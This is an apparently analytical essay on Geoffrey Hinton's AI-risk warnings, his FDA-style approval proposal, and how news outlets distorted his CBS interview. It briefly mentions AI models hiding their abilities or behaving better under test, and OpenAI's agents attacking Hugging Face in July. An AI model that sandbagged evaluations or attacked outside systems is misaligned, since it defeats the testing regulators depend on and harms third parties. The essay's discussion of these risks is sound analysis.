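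Developers can also try to make a model less dangerous before they publish it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, whose weights it published in November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

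Even if every company kept its best weights secret, some of their models' abilities would still spread through distillation, a technique Hinton helped develop and explained on the October podcast. In distillation, a smaller, cheaper model learns to imitate the full range of a large model's predictions and acquires much of what the large model can do.

### Anthropic, and approval before release

Hinton has consistently treated Anthropic as better than its rivals, but he has never been sure it would stay that way. In April 2025 he called it "the most concerned with safety" of the big AI companies and noted that many safety researchers who left OpenAI had gone there, but he worried that its investors might push it to release products too early. In December he told Tapper that Anthropic was "probably" still the most concerned, while OpenAI had gradually put more emphasis on profit and Meta had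 always cared more about profit than safety. According to the Substack essay *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he later described Anthropic as "caught in a bind" because it needs to raise money to compete.

By September 2026, the pressure Hinton described was easy to see at Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public while competing with OpenAI, and one of its researchers had resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI development. Anthropic faces this pressure whether or not its leaders are sincere, because it needs advanced models to attract money and customers, and it needs the money to train the next models.

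Still, Hinton praised its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the following month. Amodei had published "Pace the Frontier", a plan for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. On the podcast, Hinton gave the plan an A and Amodei's courage in proposing it an A+. But when the host, Nayeema Raza, asked which industry leader he trusted most, Hinton named Jeff Dean, a Google scientist he had worked with for years, rather than Amodei or Altman.

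Hinton's own demands had also grown. In December 2025 he told Tapper that the least governments could do was make companies test their chatbots properly before release, so that the chatbots would not, for example, encourage children to kill themselves. In September 2026 he joined calls to slow AI down (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*).

In October he proposed that companies get approval before releasing a model, much as drug makers must convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe. *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported his reasoning that a company can't just invent a drug and start selling it, and that satisfying the FDA takes a great deal of work and something like a billion dollars. Hinton thought AI needed an approval process at least that demanding. He guessed that the situation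 might become far worse in only a year or two because people were already using AI to improve AI, though he said this was speculation.

Hinton's system would mainly shift the burden of proof from the government to the company. The company would have to show that its model was safe, and a regulator with doubts could withhold approval. Under the bill that Anthropic had circulated, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

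Testing AI is harder than testing drugs, however. A drug doesn't act differently because it is being tested, so a well-run trial is a fair guide to what it will do in later patients. Hinton worries that an AI may hide its abilities, or behave better in a test than afterwards. A regulator would need tests that such a model could not fool, and nobody has fully reliable ones. A billion-dollar approval process would also favor the largest companies and so concentrate power further.

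Approval before release would also come too late for some dangers. Hinton pointed out on the podcast that a stored model does nothing by itself, and that the risk begins when a company runs the model, which testing requires. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that a model can do damage outside a company before any customer has used it.

Other measures that Hinton backed in October 2026 address this problem more directly. *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) reported that Hinton, Bengio and more than 400 colleagues wanted companies to keep models that can hack disconnected from the internet by default. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reported that the scientists also wanted AI security breaches made public.

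## How did other news outlets report the interview, and what changed in the retelling?

Other outlets began reporting on the interview within about a day. Most led with the 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover and put Hinton's criticism of the companies further down. They usually quoted him correctly, but several left out his admission that the figure was a guess, and a few applied it to a different outcome.

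### How the story spread

CBS aired its segment on Saturday 26 April 2025. By Sunday afternoon, the British entertainment site LADbible had published *‘Godfather of AI’ shares terrifying chances that humanity could be replaced* (Harker, 2025), which combined the main points of the CBS article with older quotations from Hinton. Fortune and the technology site TechRadar followed on Monday, both with material missing from the CBS article. Fortune reported that Hinton had changed his mind about jobs, and TechRadar reported that he had spread his savings across three banks, so their writers had probably seen more of the interview.

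Business Insider, the Daily Mail, the technology site TechSpot, the Indian broadcaster NDTV, UNILAD Tech and two local Fox stations had covered the interview by about 1 May. An aggregator's page for the CBS Mornings video also lists a 6 May story in the Spanish newspaper 20minutos. Many people could also hear Hinton directly, since the full interview had about 442,500 views on YouTube by 9 May.

Some of these outlets were working from each other's reports. UNILAD Tech credited Business Insider. TechSpot and NDTV's *'Godfather Of AI' Reveals The Odds Of Humanity Being Overrun By Machines* both quoted Hinton's sentence about agreeing with Elon Musk in the Daily Mail's wording, which differs slightly from Fortune's. TechSpot put that sentence in single quotation marks, as the Daily Mail had, but used double ones everywhere else.

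FOX 5 New York's *'Godfather of AI' issues 'dire' warning about future of humanity* (2025) listed CBS News and the University of Toronto's website as its sources and copied the CBS article's odd spelling of Musk's company, "X-AI". FOX 32 Chicago's *'Godfather of AI' issues 'dire' warning about future of humanity* (2025) carried the same text at the same hour, so the number of stories is a poor guide to how many journalists listened to the interview.

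Techmeme, a site that collects technology news, linked directly to the CBS video under a very different headline. An automatic repost on a blog shows that it began *Geoffrey Hinton fears AI companies are under-investing in safety research*, then mentioned military use, model weights and the push for less regulation. This was close to CBS's own description of the broadcast segment, which was also about companies neglecting safety. The headline fairly summarizes what Hinton wanted changed, but it doesn't mention the danger of a takeover, which was his reason for wanting those changes.

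The table compares nine of the accounts.

| Outlet | Headline or opening claim | "Wild guess" kept? | Charges against companies | Dissenting expert quoted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | AI could take control from humans | No | Lobbying, safety research, military use | No |
| Techmeme | Companies invest too little in safety research | No estimate given | Lobbying, safety research, military use, model weights | No |
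| LADbible, by Harker | AI could replace humanity | No | Lobbying, safety research | No |
| Fortune, by Nolan | AI is like a cute tiger cub | Yes | Lobbying, profit | No |
| TechRadar | Hinton is more worried than ever | No | Profit, neglect of safety | No |
| TechSpot | AI industry poses a threat to humanity | Yes | Lobbying, safety research, military use | Yes, Yann LeCun |
| NDTV | Odds of machines overrunning humanity | Yes | Lobbying, safety research | No |
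| FOX 5 New York | "Dire" warning about humanity's future | No | Lobbying, safety research | No |
| PPC Land | Superintelligence takeover within two decades | Yes | Lobbying, safety research, model weights | No |

### What happened to the estimate

CBS's own article left out "wild guess" and said that Hinton "estimates" a 10 to 20 percent risk, which makes the figure sound as if he had calculated it. A reporter who read only that article would not have known about the hedge, which probably explains why LADbible and Fox left it out too. Fortune, TechSpot, NDTV and PPC Land kept the hedge. However, the AI-generated summary at the top of NDTV's page gave the percentage without it and said AI "could surpass human control", which is hard to make sense of.

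The Daily Mail reported Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent as "one in five", which is the top of his range. The middle is roughly one in seven.

Hinton talked about AI taking control, but other outlets described a different outcome. Harker wrote that AI might "supplant humanity and replace us on this planet", and NDTV's headline described machines overrunning humanity. People could survive AI taking control, but presumably not being replaced by it. Harker sensibly told readers that a 10 to 20 percent chance means it probably won't happen, which none of the other accounts in the table spelled out.

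Hinton had called it unfortunate that he agreed with Musk. *Will AI take over humanity?*, a slideshow from the Indian outlet Asianet Newsable, leaves out this reluctance and says that "both experts" warn about advanced AI.

Fortune gave the fullest account of Hinton's uncertainty, because it also quoted him putting the chance between 1 and 99 percent. But it followed this with his remark that "pretty much all the experts" could agree on that range, and did not mention that LeCun puts the risk far below 1 percent. PPC Land's version begins with the more cautious "most of the experts in the field". Hinton may well have said both, in which case Fortune's readers saw only the stronger claim.

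### AGI, superintelligence and the date of a takeover

Fortune reported that Hinton expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in ten years or less. Business Insider described AI surpassing people in every domain, which is closer to PPC Land's account, where Hinton's ten-year forecast is for superintelligence. Fortune's wording makes his prediction milder than it was, since AGI only has to match people.

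TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever about the future* said that Hinton "didn't directly address" AGI. That may be literally true if he never used the term, but it is misleading because he had forecast something more capable than AGI and given a date for it.

PPC Land made more serious mistakes about dates. It presented Hinton's range of 4 to 19 years as a significant acceleration, although this was only his earlier range minus one year. It also claimed in its headline that a takeover would come within two decades, but Hinton's range was for the arrival of superintelligence. A takeover might come much later, and he estimated an 80 to 90 percent chance that it never will.

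PPC Land also dated the conversation itself to 26 April, which was only the day it aired.

### What happened to the charges against the companies

Every outlet in the table except TechRadar reported Hinton's complaint about lobbying. TechRadar wrote more generally that the companies cared too much about short-term profits. Most of the others used the same two sentences as the CBS article, ending with "but they want less". PPC Land's longer version continues with "because they want short-term profits". Fortune and TechSpot mentioned profit separately, as CBS had. NDTV did not, so its readers didn't learn why Hinton thought the companies were lobbying.

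Only two of the nine accounts, Techmeme's headline and PPC Land's article, included Hinton's objection to publishing model weights. The most likely reason is that the CBS article didn't mention it. The objection also takes longer to explain than his tiger cub comparison.

CBS's enquiry to the AI labs was the most useful reporting in its article because it tested Hinton's charges instead of relying on his word. None of the other eight accounts mentioned the result. TechRadar called the charge of neglecting safety "hard to verify", although CBS had already tried to verify part of it and reported that the companies would not help.

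TechSpot made two of the charges stronger. CBS wrote that the share of computing power the labs gave to safety was a "much smaller fraction" than a third. TechSpot called it a "tiny fraction", although no lab had disclosed its share. TechSpot also wrote that Google had promised never to allow military uses of its AI, but Google's actual promise was narrower.

TechRadar concluded that Hinton "doesn't offer any answers" about what to do next, but he had given several, including more safety research and public pressure on governments.

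### Altered and shortened quotations

Almost every account quotes Hinton's tiger cub analogy, but the wording varies. CBS printed it as two sentences, ending with "you should worry". TechRadar began its quotation with "It's just such a cute tiger cub" and omitted those last words, which leaves the sentence unfinished. Hinton probably did say TechRadar's opening words, since a summary of Business Insider's article quotes them too. They probably came between the two sentences that CBS printed without marking a gap.

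TechRadar's more important cut was Hinton's reason for not despairing. It reported that he "doesn't despair", then quoted him on living at a very special point in history. PPC Land's fuller quotation includes the reason, "mainly because even I find it very hard to take it seriously". Without it, TechRadar's version could be read as mild reassurance, although Hinton was admitting that his feelings don't yet match what he believes.

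Business Insider's headline was *'Godfather of AI' says he's 'glad' to be 77*, followed by the explanation that AI probably won't take over the world in his lifetime. In the article, Hinton was only "kind of glad". TechRadar and 20minutos also used his joke about his age. Fox's headline is harder to defend because it puts the word "dire" in quotation marks, though the word appears nowhere in the story.

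NDTV quoted Hinton as wanting companies to give a "third of their computing power" to safety. CBS had quoted him only as saying "like a third" and wrote the rest in its own words, so NDTV attributed a reporter's words to Hinton. The meaning is the same, but NDTV's version makes him sound more exact than he was.

PPC Land quotes Hinton as saying that he has "never seen a protest" about AI and that no real political movement exists around the idea. The remark may well be Silva-Braga's, because it reads more like an interviewer inviting a response. It would be worth checking the recording before quoting Hinton on the absence of protests.

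The CBS article also overstated one of his hopes, writing that he believes AI will "potentially solve climate change", and TechSpot repeated this. PPC Land reported more modest hopes for AI and the climate.

### Mistakes about the Nobel Prize

LADbible described Hinton's Nobel Prize more accurately than CBS had. CBS tied the prize to next-word prediction, which the official citation does not mention. Harker's LADbible article repeated the line about next-word prediction but did not connect it to the prize, and then quoted the citation.

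Two newsletters made more errors than PPC Land, which had only dated the prize a year early. The Hustle Hub's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says world is not prepared for what's coming* called him "Jeffrey" and said he won the prize in December 2023. Duo Discover's article of the same title opened with the same text, including the misspelling. Both headlines spelled his name correctly, so the text may have come from an automatic transcript of the video.

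### Second opinions

Few outlets asked whether Hinton was right. TechSpot was the only one in the table to quote an expert who disagreed. It cited LeCun, another of the "godfathers" of AI, who had called the supposed threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023, before this interview.

When other outlets cited a second expert, that expert was usually also worried about AI. Fortune cited Yoshua Bengio, who has also warned of a takeover. NDTV cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said that AGI was five to ten years away and that society wasn't ready for it. Business Insider did more checking than most, asking Hinton and Google for comment.

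### Later use of the quotations

Fortune returned to the April interview in August, when Hinton, at a conference in Las Vegas, proposed giving AI maternal instincts. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reused the tiger cub analogy and the lobbying quotation, and correctly dated them to April. She also gave his 10 to 20 percent estimate, which she dated to June, as the chance of AI "displacing and wiping out humans". In April, Fortune had given the same range as the chance of a takeover and called it a wild guess. The August article omitted that caveat and followed the extinction figure almost immediately with the tiger cub analogy, which Hinton had used in April to explain why people should worry about losing control.
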